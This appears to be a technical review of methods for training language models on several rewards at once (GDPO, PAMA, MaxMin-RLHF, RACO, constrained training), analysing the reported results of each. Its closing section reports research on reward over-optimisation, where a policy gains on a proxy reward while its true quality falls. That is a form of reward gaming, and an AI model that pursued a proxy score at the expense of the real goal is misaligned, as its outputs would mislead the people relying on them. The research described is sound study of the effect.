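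Arithmetic helps explain this for summed rewards. Let w be the weight on length. A long response loses w, so it earns more on average only if the extra length raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. With w at 0.5, the chance must rise by more than 50 percentage points, which probably happens on few problems. With w at 0.25, the threshold is 25 points, which some hard problems may meet. Halving the weight may slow learning of the length limit, but it barely changes which responses earn more on average.

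### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

A conditioned reward credits one quality only if the response also achieves another. Liu and colleagues replaced the length reward with one that is 1 if the response is both correct and within 4,000 tokens, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is then 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct answer over the limit, and 1 + w for a correct answer within it, where w is the weight on the length reward.

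A model might solve a hard problem in 20 per cent of responses that stay within the length limit and 45 per cent of those that exceed it. With w at 0.5, the plain sum averages 0.70 for short responses and 0.45 for long ones, so training favours brevity. The conditioned reward averages 0.30 for short responses and still 0.45 for long ones. On an easy problem, with success rates of 95 and 97 per cent, the conditioned reward is still much higher for short responses.

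The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over the five mathematics tests, with the percentage of responses over the limit in brackets. The original model scored 68.0, with 54.2% of its responses over the limit.

| Length weight | Plain, GRPO | Plain, GDPO | Conditioned, GRPO | Conditioned, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.3 (0.9) | 68.8 (0.2) | 68.3 (10.7) | 70.4 (4.9) |
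| 0.75 | 67.8 (1.0) | 68.7 (0.5) | 70.0 (14.6) | 70.4 (12.1) |
| 0.5 | 68.7 (0.9) | 68.6 (0.5) | 70.4 (17.1) | 70.8 (12.3) |
| 0.25 | 68.8 (2.1) | 69.3 (1.6) | 70.6 (20.2) | 71.2 (13.8) |

With the conditioned reward, lowering the weight steadily increases the share of long responses, as expected. The early drop in correctness also becomes much smaller. Most accuracies rise by one to two points, but violations also increase.

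This is also the paper's best evidence for GDPO. At a weight of 1, GDPO matches the accuracy that GRPO reaches at 0.5, with less than a third of the violations. But comparing the two only at a weight of 1 would exaggerate GDPO's lead in accuracy, because GRPO gains 2.3 points when the weight falls to 0.25.

Conditioning also helps in groups where every answer is wrong. In those groups, a plain length reward is the only one that varies, so the policy learns to write shorter wrong answers. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *LightningRL* when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for both accuracy and speed, and they discarded every group without a correct answer. A conditioned reward has much the same effect, because it is zero for every answer in such a group. But a policy that rarely succeeds at the hard task then learns almost nothing about the easy one.

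Liu and colleagues also used a conditioned length reward in programming, together with rewards for passing tests and for running without errors. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained with all three rewards, the share of tests passed under GDPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.7 percentage points on each of four benchmarks. GDPO had fewer length violations and fewer errors on all four. On CodeContests, for example, both passed 65.6 per cent of tests, but GDPO had a violation rate of 15.8 per cent and an error rate of 2.5 per cent, compared with 19.3 and 3.9 per cent for GRPO.

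The condition can also be reversed, so that another reward counts only if the length is acceptable. For image captions, Ye and colleagues give a reward for good writing only if the caption's length, relative to a reference caption, falls within a set range. The range needs both an upper and a lower limit because longer captions cover more of the image and shorter ones contain fewer mistakes, so their other rewards push length in opposite directions.

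*HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2025) replaced the fixed limit with h, the length of the shortest correct answer found so far for each problem. A response of length l gets a length score of cos(πl/2h), which is positive below h, negative above it, and stays at −1 beyond 2h. This score is capped at 0 for wrong answers and cannot fall below −0.7 for correct ones. Correctness adds 1, so every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. If h is 500 tokens, a correct answer of 167 tokens gets a total reward of 1.87, and one of 1,000 tokens gets 0.3.

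Three 1.5-billion-parameter models were trained with GRPO on 2,000 problems each. As a control, the training was repeated without the length score. The table gives average accuracy and response length over three mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Correctness only | With length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 64.1%, 7,710 tokens | 66.0%, 5,674 | 62.2%, 3,937 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 70.8%, 4,764 tokens | 71.6%, 4,355 | 66.3%, 3,205 |
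| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 42.5%, 1,681 tokens | 43.5%, 844 | 41.0%, 694 |

HAPO roughly halves response length compared with the original DeepSeek model, but lowers accuracy by about two points. Training on correctness alone produced more than half of that reduction in length and raised accuracy. Compared with this control, adding the length score shortened responses by 1,737 tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. HAPO's length target, h, can only get tighter, so one lucky short answer can lower it for the rest of training. A fixed limit, by contrast, stops influencing training once all responses meet it.

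### Independent tests and refinements of GDPO

He and colleagues repeated the tool-calling experiment with the same training data and a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO was again more accurate than GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters (33.8 per cent against 32.6), but less accurate at 3 billion (35.6 per cent against 36.3). In a separate test on summaries, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 18.8 out of 20 with GDPO and 18.2 with GRPO. These figures are averages over four rounds of evaluation, not over repeated training runs.

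Ye and colleagues report that models that process images produce better captions when trained with GDPO than with GRPO. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, found that GDPO raised accuracy by about 2 per cent on average in such models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Jiang, Song and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) report the most negative result in *DVAO*. They trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and for staying within a length limit. The table gives averages over five tests.

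| Method | 4B accuracy | 4B within limit | 8B accuracy | 8B within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| GRPO on summed rewards | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Separate normalisation, no batch step | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

GDPO left both models far less accurate than before training. The same normalisation without the batch step worked about as well as GRPO, so separate normalisation alone did not cause the collapse, but the batch step may have. If 5 per cent of the responses in a batch have advantages of about ±1 and the rest have zero, the batch standard deviation is about 0.22, and dividing by it makes the nonzero advantages 4.5 times as large. Over 90 per cent of responses were within the length limit before training, so the length reward probably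 varied in few groups. In their mathematics runs, Liu and colleagues filtered out groups whose responses all had the same reward, which would limit this effect. The result is so far from theirs that an implementation error is also possible.

In Jiang and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO was more accurate than one trained with GRPO on summed rewards (60.1 per cent against 58.4), but it produced the right format less often (68.1 per cent against 76.4). With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO did better on both measures.

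Several refinements are designed to stop rewards with little variation from gaining too much influence. SAW, a method from He and colleagues, multiplies each of GDPO's separate advantages by a factor based on the reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. If the whole batch resembled the four-response example above, the factors would be about 0.04 for the nearly maximised reward and 1.96 for the other, and response 1 would be clearly ahead again. Adding SAW to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy from 33.8 to 34.0 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters and from 35.6 to 36.6 per cent at 3 billion. SAW's weakness is that adding a constant to a reward changes the coefficient without changing which responses are better.

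Another option is to take the mean and standard deviation from a longer record than one group. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, keep running figures for each group of users with similar tastes. In a test of film recommendations with an 8-billion model, this raised accuracy from 63.8 to 65.8 per cent. They apply the idea to users and not to separate rewards, but it could prevent a small chance difference within one group from producing a large advantage. (They also compare their method with one called GDPO, which is an unrelated variant of DPO.)

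DVAO, Jiang and colleagues' own method, weights each separate advantage by its reward's standard deviation. This cancels the division by σ_k, and the formula simplifies to

A(y) = (r_w(y) − μ) / (w₁σ₁ + … + w_Nσ_N).

DVAO changes only the denominator of GRPO's advantage, so the designer's original weights apply again and responses in a group keep their GRPO order. When rewards conflict, their sum can vary very little even though each reward varies a lot, and GRPO then inflates small differences. Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 and 0.9 on the other. The last response's total is only 0.1 below the rest, but GRPO gives it an advantage of −1.73, compared with −0.08 under DVAO.

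In Nvidia's two-response example, DVAO, like GRPO, gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Yet DVAO was more accurate than GDPO in all four of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons. If those results hold up, failing to distinguish the two cases is probably not GRPO's main weakness with several rewards.

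## Algorithms that set the weights during training

Normalisation changes how much each reward counts within a group of responses, but the designer still chooses the weights. Several algorithms set the weights instead, revising them at every training step. Most of these use each reward's gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the average of that reward fastest. Training on a weighted sum of the rewards moves the model along the weighted average of their gradients. Two gradients conflict if they point more than 90 degrees apart, because a small step along one then lowers the other reward.

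Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (3, 0) for the sentiment reward and (−1, 1) for the length reward. With equal weights, the model moves in the direction (1, 0.5). The inner product of this step with each gradient gives the change in that reward, so per unit of learning rate, the sentiment reward rises by 3.0 and the length reward falls by 0.5. A step in the direction (0.18, 0.71) would have raised both rewards.

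### MGDA and Pareto stationary points

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for a step that improves every objective. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, introduced it, and Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. Given gradients g₁ to g_N, MGDA chooses non-negative weights that add up to one and minimise

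‖c₁g₁ + … + c_N g_N‖².

This is the min-norm problem, and its solution is the shortest vector that any mixture of the gradients can produce. For two gradients, Sener and Koltun give the answer directly:

c₁ = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²,

cut off at 0 and 1. In the example, c₁ is 5/17, or about 0.29, which gives the step (0.18, 0.71) and raises each reward by 0.53. When both weights are positive, the two gains are always equal.

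If the shortest vector is zero, no direction improves every reward to first order, and the model is at a Pareto stationary point (some papers call it Pareto critical). Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto stationary, but the reverse is not true, just as a single-reward run can stall at a local maximum. According to the 2024 survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning*, reaching a Pareto stationary point is the most that such algorithms can guarantee for neural networks. If the losses were convex, that point would also be at least weakly Pareto-optimal.

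Pareto stationarity is a weak guarantee for two further reasons. First, if one reward's gradient is zero, MGDA can put all the weight on that reward, and the point counts as stationary however much the other rewards could improve. With the clipped length reward for the small GPT-2, this would happen once every response was longer than the cap. Second, ordinary weighted-sum training also stops at Pareto stationary points, because the gradients cancel under its weights. So proving that a method converges to such a point does not show it is better than a weighted sum.

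MGDA also gives more weight to smaller gradients. If two gradients are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 5, the shorter one gets 96 per cent of the weight. GRPO on summed rewards has the opposite bias, towards the reward that varies most. In both cases, an arbitrary choice of scale can determine the outcome. MGDA has no input for a user's preference, so the trade-off it reaches depends on the starting point and the course of training.

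The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes a lot of computation because each objective needs its own backward pass, the step that computes gradients. Sener and Koltun's variant, MGDA-UB, needs only one backward pass because it uses gradients with respect to the output of the layers that all tasks share. It minimises an upper bound on the norm of the combined gradient, whereas MGDA minimises the norm itself. *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (2023) points out that solving MGDA's minimisation problem with gradients from small batches gives a biased update direction.

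### How PAMA works

He and Maghsudi designed PAMA to solve a version of the min-norm problem without separate gradients. The model has one value head per reward, so every token gets one advantage per reward.

1. It sets negative advantages to zero, so A_i = max(A′_i, 0), where A′_i is the ordinary PPO advantage for reward i. He and Maghsudi call this Noon PPO, for "no negative". An update can raise a token's probability but never directly lower it.
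2. It replaces the gradient norm with an upper bound. For a single token, each reward's gradient is its advantage times the same vector, which depends only on the token's probability. Hence ‖Σ c_i g_i‖² ≤ (Σ c_i A_i)² · ‖∇π / π_ref‖², and since the last factor does not involve the weights, PAMA can ignore it.
3. It minimises (Σ c_i A_i)². A weighted average of non-negative numbers cannot be lower than the smallest of them, so all the weight goes to the smallest advantage.

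The table applies this rule to four invented tokens and compares it with an equally weighted sum.

| Token | Sentiment advantage | Length advantage | Weighted sum | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.00 | 0 |

PAMA reinforces only tokens 1 and 3, which are better than expected on both rewards. Token 2 greatly improves sentiment but gets no update because it slightly shortens the review. The weighted sum reinforces token 2 more than any other token.

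This rule suits compatible rewards such as sentiment and length. If the rewards were for length and brevity, every token's two advantages would have opposite signs and PAMA would learn nothing. For cases in between, suppose the two advantages are jointly normal with mean zero. A quarter of tokens are then positive on both if the advantages are uncorrelated, but only 14 per cent are at a correlation of −0.65, roughly the correlation between harmlessness and helpfulness. Unless each advantage is normalised separately, the minimum will usually come from the reward with the smaller scale.

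### Results at three model sizes

He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and a method they call MGDA-UB. Their appendix gives average rewards on test prompts for the smallest and largest models.

| Method | GPT-2 (125M): sentiment | GPT-2 (125M): length | LLaMA-2 (7B): harmlessness | LLaMA-2 (7B): length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA-UB | 1.47 | 1.19 | −0.28 | 9.08 |
| Weighted sum | 1.62 | 1.23 | −0.13 | 5.35 |
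| PAMA | 2.32 | 1.42 | 0.44 | 3.14 |

The GPT-2 result, from eight seeds, is the strongest because PAMA's policy scores best on both rewards. Its lead in sentiment is more informative than its lead in length, because its length score is close to the cap of 1.5 and sentiment has no cap.

In the single-seed experiment with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), PAMA raised both humour and length, while the weighted sum mainly raised length. With MGDA-UB, both rewards fell during training.

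The LLaMA-2 experiment also used one seed. PAMA's policy was the most harmless but had the lowest length score, while MGDA-UB's was the least harmless and had the highest. The methods rank in opposite orders on the two rewards, so none dominates another. He and Maghsudi nevertheless write that PAMA consistently outperforms the baselines and "effectively optimizes both harmlessness and length". By their figures, PAMA is better than the weighted sum only if one point of harmlessness is worth more than 3.9 points of length reward, and better than MGDA-UB only if it is worth more than 8.2. A weighted sum with more weight on harmlessness might have reached a similar outcome, but the listed settings do not include the weights, and the comparison has only one weighted-sum result.

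### Problems with PAMA's proof, cost estimate and baselines

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but the proof treats the policy as a single number, so gradients can differ only in size and sign. A real policy has a separate probability for every token in every context, and the result can fail there.

Suppose the policy has two equally likely options in each of two contexts. In the first context, the options have sentiment and length advantages of (2, −0.1) and (−2, 0.1). In the second, they have (−0.1, 2) and (0.1, −2). No option is positive on both rewards, so PAMA, applied token by token as in its derivation, makes no update. Yet choosing the first option more often in both contexts would raise both rewards, so the policy is not at a Pareto stationary point. With an equally weighted sum, each first option would have an advantage of 0.95, so training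 would make it more likely.

The paper's estimate of the computation required is also misleading. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, it compares about 10¹² operations for methods such as MGDA with 10 for PAMA, but these figures include only the operations needed to choose the weights. Every method must also run the model forwards and backwards, which by a common rule of thumb takes six operations per parameter per token. For 32 responses of 200 tokens, that is about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, so choosing the weights with a method such as MGDA would add less than 0.3 per cent.

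MGDA's extra computation comes mainly from additional backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, MGDA makes a training pass take about 1.7 times as long with two rewards and seven times as long with ten, not counting the time to generate responses. Storing several gradients also takes memory. PAMA avoids the extra passes and storage, which is useful, but the saving is far smaller than a factor of 10¹¹. For the 7-billion-parameter model, He and Maghsudi also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full model, so the gradients were far shorter than the estimate assumes.

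The baselines leave it unclear why PAMA performs better. The version of MGDA-UB in these experiments differs from Sener and Koltun's. It calculates weights from the advantages, as PAMA does, but keeps the negative advantages and applies the weights to ordinary PPO losses. The large gap between it and PAMA therefore suggests that discarding negative advantages matters a great deal. He and Maghsudi did not test a weighted sum that also discards them, which might match PAMA without taking any minimum.

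PAMA did badly in an independent test. Lu and colleagues reimplemented it for their paper on dynamic reward weighting because its code was not public. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. PAMA reached an accuracy of 0.36 with responses averaging 1,936 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048. Fixed weights reached about 0.83 with around 700 tokens. With three rewards, even fewer tokens are good on every one, so PAMA may have had too little to learn from. The reimplementation may also contain an error, or the original settings may not suit this task.

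### MaxMin-RLHF: training on the lowest reward

PAMA takes a minimum for each token. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take it over average rewards instead. Their rewards stand for groups of people with different tastes, and the objective is to

maximise over π: min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_u is the reward model for group u. In each round, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward and makes a PPO update for the group with the lowest. If nobody knows who belongs to which group, it first sorts the annotators. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains the models on their assigned people, and repeats.

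Each round gives weight to only one reward, but over many rounds the process amounts to a search for suitable weights. In the four-review example with β at 0.5, the max-min policy is the best policy for weights of about 0.40 on sentiment and 0.60 on length. It averages 0.57 on each reward, whereas equal weights give 0.62 on sentiment and 0.51 on length.

The result, like the minimum scalarised return, depends on where each reward scale has its zero. Adding a point to every sentiment score in that example would make the algorithm train on length alone. This is a practical problem for learned rewards, because choices between two responses reveal only differences in reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) notes that these choices determine each group's reward only up to an additive constant, so comparing groups requires a further assumption. *MPO* (2025), which proposes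 a way to combine preferences with less computation, states that balancing competing objectives makes both max-min and weighted-sum training unstable.

Chakraborty and colleagues' small experiment used GPT-2 and IMDb reviews. They simulated a majority that always chose the more positive review and a minority that always chose the shorter one. The majority supplied 80 per cent of the preference data. After PPO with a single reward model trained on all the data, GPT-2 wrote positive but long reviews. With the max-min objective, its reviews were positive and concise. They report these results as plots and do not state the number of training runs.

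The single reward model favours positive reviews because of the group sizes. If two reviews differ only in sentiment, 90 per cent of people choose the positive one: the whole majority and half the minority. If they differ only in length, 60 per cent choose the shorter one. Such models learn rewards on a log-odds scale, where these preferences are 2.20 and 0.41, so the single reward is close to a weighted sum with over five times as much weight on sentiment as on brevity. The experiment did not include a more balanced weighted sum of the two known rewards, which would have been a harder baseline.

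The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. It covered three pairs of groups, and the sorting procedure placed every user in the correct group after four iterations. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. Group B is the minority in the 10:1 rows.

| Training | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
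|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

At 10:1, the single-reward policies do worse for group B than the original model does. On the first pair, a single reward model trained at this ratio predicted 42 per cent of the minority's choices, fewer than random guessing would. But the MaxMin reward models appear to have been trained on evenly split data, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. MaxMin is ahead in all six columns of that row, by 2.9 points on average. Each figure comes from 50 test prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points, so MaxMin's advantage over a single reward trained on balanced data is uncertain.

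Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. Max-min training approached equal treatment only when the minority supplied about 20 per cent of the data, the same share as in the original experiment. With less data, the minority's reward model was inaccurate, and training to maximise its scores did not help the minority much.

In their own version of the task, the majority preferred concise reviews and the minority mostly preferred positive ones. The minority's average score under max-min training was 0.67 when it made up 20 per cent of the population and 0.59 when it made up 1 per cent, compared with 0.81 when training used the true rewards. They then had all groups share a layer of the reward model, so that everyone's data helped train the minority's reward model. This raised the minority's score at 1 per cent to 0.69. On mathematics problems with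 a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the shared layer helped when the minority made up 10 per cent or less, but did slightly worse than separate reward models at 15 and 20 per cent.

### Dynamic reward weighting

Lu and colleagues propose two ways to adjust rewards during training. The simpler one uses hypervolume. The designer's weights stay fixed, and the software keeps a record of the best trade-offs so far. After each step, it tests the model on validation problems and measures how much the new result adds to the hypervolume of that record. It then multiplies all rewards in the next step by

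0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV),

where ΔHV is the added hypervolume. The multiplier is 0.5 if the model has made no progress and approaches 2 if it has made a lot.

Despite the name, this leaves the relative weights unchanged. With REINFORCE and RLOO, two simpler relatives of PPO, the multiplier acts much like a change in the learning rate. With GRPO it should have no effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any factor common to all responses. Unless Lu and colleagues omitted that division, the differences they report with GRPO, including the rise in accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850, reflect variation between runs.

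They compared this method with fixed weights on Qwen3-8B, using three settings of the weights and three training algorithms. It did better than fixed weights on accuracy, length and clarity together in four of the nine comparisons, and results were mixed in the other five. For REINFORCE, whose speed varied widely between runs, they repeated each run three times and reported the fastest to converge.

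The second method does change the weights. At each step it computes a separate gradient for every reward and multiplies reward i's weight by exp(η I_i / μ), where

I_i = g_i · (g₁ + … + g_N),

η is the learning rate and μ controls how fast the weights move. It then rescales the weights to add up to one. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large or agrees with the others. In the two-parameter example, I is 6 for sentiment and −1 for length, so weight moves to sentiment and length falls even faster. MGDA would do the opposite and protect length.

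Lu and colleagues derive the weighting rule by choosing the weights that most improve the unweighted sum of all rewards at the next step. The final target is therefore still the equally weighted sum, and changing the weights can only help the model reach it faster or avoid a poor stopping point.

In its own comparison, the gradient-based method with GRPO matched the accuracy of the best fixed weights and produced responses at least 20 per cent shorter. But the fixed-weight runs in that comparison used a decaying learning rate and almost no clipping, which were chosen to suit the gradient-based method. The same weights often did better in the hypervolume experiment, which used a constant learning rate and ordinary clipping. The table shows accuracy, response length in tokens and clarity. Both fixed-weight columns use weights of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 each for conciseness and clarity.

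| Algorithm | Gradient-based weights | Fixed weights, same settings | Fixed weights, hypervolume experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 0.802 / 1,202 / 0.868 | 0.755 / 1,361 / 0.825 | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 |
| RLOO | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 |

The method's lead with GRPO almost disappears when compared against the last column. With REINFORCE, its responses are more accurate but less clear and nearly twice as long. With RLOO, its responses are slightly clearer but less accurate and longer. Much of the method's apparent advantage therefore comes from training settings that put the baseline at a disadvantage.

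The gradient-based method reached its best trade-offs in about six fewer steps than fixed weights, out of roughly 70. However, computing separate gradients takes time, and an average run lasted 24 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 14 hours for the hypervolume method, even though Lu and colleagues computed the gradients only for the middle layers. They report little gain on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shortening responses consistently reduced accuracy.

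The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2. Most of the difference went to accuracy, whose weight rose throughout training. This fits the evidence from GDPO and related methods that models learn conciseness sooner than accuracy.

### Conflicting preferences without reward models

RACO, the method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), applies gradient methods to DPO and needs no reward model. Each objective has its own preferred response in every pair and its own DPO loss. Adding the losses with fixed weights can produce a step that improves one objective and harms another, as in the two-parameter example.

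RACO builds on CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent), which corrects the weighted gradient g₀. CAGrad picks the direction that maximises the smallest gain among the objectives, within a distance of c‖g₀‖ from g₀, where c is between 0 and 1. In the example, with equal weights and c at 0.4, the correction raises the change in length from −0.5 to +0.13 and reduces the gain in sentiment from 3.0 to 2.05. Unlike MGDA, CAGrad stays close to the trade-off the user asked for.

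The correction is a mixture of the gradients. Chen and colleagues found that when the user's weights are uneven, CAGrad can give the less important objective too large a share of this mixture. RACO therefore caps each objective's share at the user's weight for it. In their tests, the cap helped most with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and made little difference with equal weights.

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to points where the user's weighted loss is stationary. Uncorrected training on the weighted loss targets the same points, so RACO's benefit, like that of the gradient-based method, must come from the path the model's parameters take during training.

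The RACO experiments used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained to summarise Reddit posts with quality and conciseness as objectives. In 60 per cent of the 92,858 pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so the two objectives conflicted. The remaining pairs left room to improve both. The baselines were AMoPO, an earlier method with adaptive weights, and a fixed weighted sum of DPO losses, which is a suitable control because it is RACO without the correction. With uneven weights, both baselines generally improved the favoured objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. Across five settings of the weights, RACO had the best trade-off curve for both models.

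A second task was to balance helpfulness and harmlessness in four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, each with about 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.1 compared the answers and was instructed to put harmlessness first. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53 and 77 per cent of comparisons against each baseline. At lower weights the results were mixed, including one win rate of 43 per cent. The percentages are consistent with 83 test prompts. That would give a standard error of about 5 points, so many of the win rates near 50 per cent would be indistinguishable from a tie.

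RACO also adds a setting to tune, c. Chen and colleagues chose it separately for different groups of models, from 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models to 0.8 for the base models. On summaries, a larger c slightly improved quality but made the text longer, so c shifts the trade-off as well as resolving conflicts between gradients.

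## Constraints and over-optimised rewards

A designer may find it hard to say how many points of sentiment one point of length is worth, but easy to say that at least half the reviews should be long. A constraint expresses such a requirement directly. Training maximises one reward, r₀, and keeps the average of every other reward at or above a threshold θ_i:

maximise E[r₀] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[r_i] ≥ θ_i for each i.

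Reversing the constraint's inequality sets an upper limit instead of a lower one. A constraint applies only to the average across responses, whereas a conditioned reward applies a similar rule to each response.

### A weight that adjusts itself

The usual approach turns the problem into a weighted sum with adjustable weights, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, μ) = E[r₀] + Σ μ_i (E[r_i] − θ_i) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

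Each multiplier μ_i is zero or positive and acts as the weight on reward i. Training changes the policy to raise L and the multipliers to lower it, which gives the update

μ_i ← max(0, μ_i + η(θ_i − E[r_i])),

where η is a step size. A reward that falls short of its threshold gains weight, and one that exceeds it loses weight.

The table applies this rule to the four-review example, with β = 0.5, η = 1 and a requirement that half the reviews be long. It assumes the policy reaches its optimum for the current multiplier at every step.

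| Step | Multiplier | Sentiment | Length reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Limit | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0 |

Meeting the constraint barely lowers sentiment but raises the KL divergence from 0.39 to 0.49. The final policy is also the best one for a weighted sum with weights of 0.66 and 0.34 and β at 0.33. In this setting, then, weighted sums can reach any policy that a constraint can, but with a constraint the designer doesn't have to guess the weights.

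With a threshold of 0.2, the multiplier would stay at zero and the constraint would have no effect. If the designer required 60 per cent long reviews and 60 per cent short ones, both multipliers would grow without limit. Real training also changes the policy and the multipliers together, so a multiplier can overshoot before the policy has responded. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a dissertation on constrained training, Agnihotri (2025) writes that Lagrangian methods often enforce constraints weakly or oscillate.

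### MOPO: lower bounds on preferences

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, apply constraints to pairs of responses that carry one preference label per objective. Their method, MOPO, needs no reward model. It maximises the probability that the policy's response beats a comparison response on a primary objective, and it sets a lower bound on the same probability for every other objective. For given multipliers λ_k, the best policy is proportional to

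π_ref(y) · exp((p(y) + Σ λ_k q_k(y)) / τ),

where p(y) is the chance that response y wins on the primary objective, q_k(y) is its chance on secondary objective k, and τ does the work of β. MOPO then trains the language model to imitate the responses in the dataset, with more weight on those that this formula favours. Estimates from a finite dataset contain errors, so MOPO applies the bounds to deliberately pessimistic estimates of the secondary probabilities.

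The practical version is looser than the original problem. At regular intervals, it replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in each stage of training but not in total. It also resets each bound to a fraction of the policy's recent score. If the fraction is 0.9, a policy that wins 60 per cent of comparisons on a secondary objective may fall to 54 per cent after one reset and about 49 per cent after the next.

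Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on several models, the smallest being phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows the normalised rewards for phi-1.5, averaged over five runs. MODPO is a version of DPO for weighted sums, and PARM trains one reward model across all the preferences. The figures for the baselines are their best results across the preference vectors tried.

| Method | Helpful, harmless | Humorous, harmless | Free of hallucination, faithful | Preferred summary, faithful |
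|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.34, 0.35 | 0.31, 0.30 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.31, 0.27 | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.39, 0.36 |
| PARM | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.33, 0.32 | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.47, 0.49 |
| MOPO | 0.29, 0.26 | 0.37, 0.36 | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.47, 0.45 |

MOPO beats MODPO in every comparison, by up to 0.16. It dominates PARM on the two assistant tasks but not on the two summary tasks, where PARM's summaries are more faithful. The gaps between MOPO and PARM are at most 0.04, and the standard deviations range from 0.02 to 0.08, so five runs are too few to tell the two methods apart.

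### When more reward means worse text

A lower bound on a reward is appropriate only if extra reward does no harm. For a proxy reward, this holds only up to a point, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. Next, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO to maximise a proxy's score. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score continued to rise, an effect they call over-optimisation.

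With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The formula implies a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b · d. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). At 55 nats the whole gain has gone.

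Best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, followed d(a − bd) instead. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

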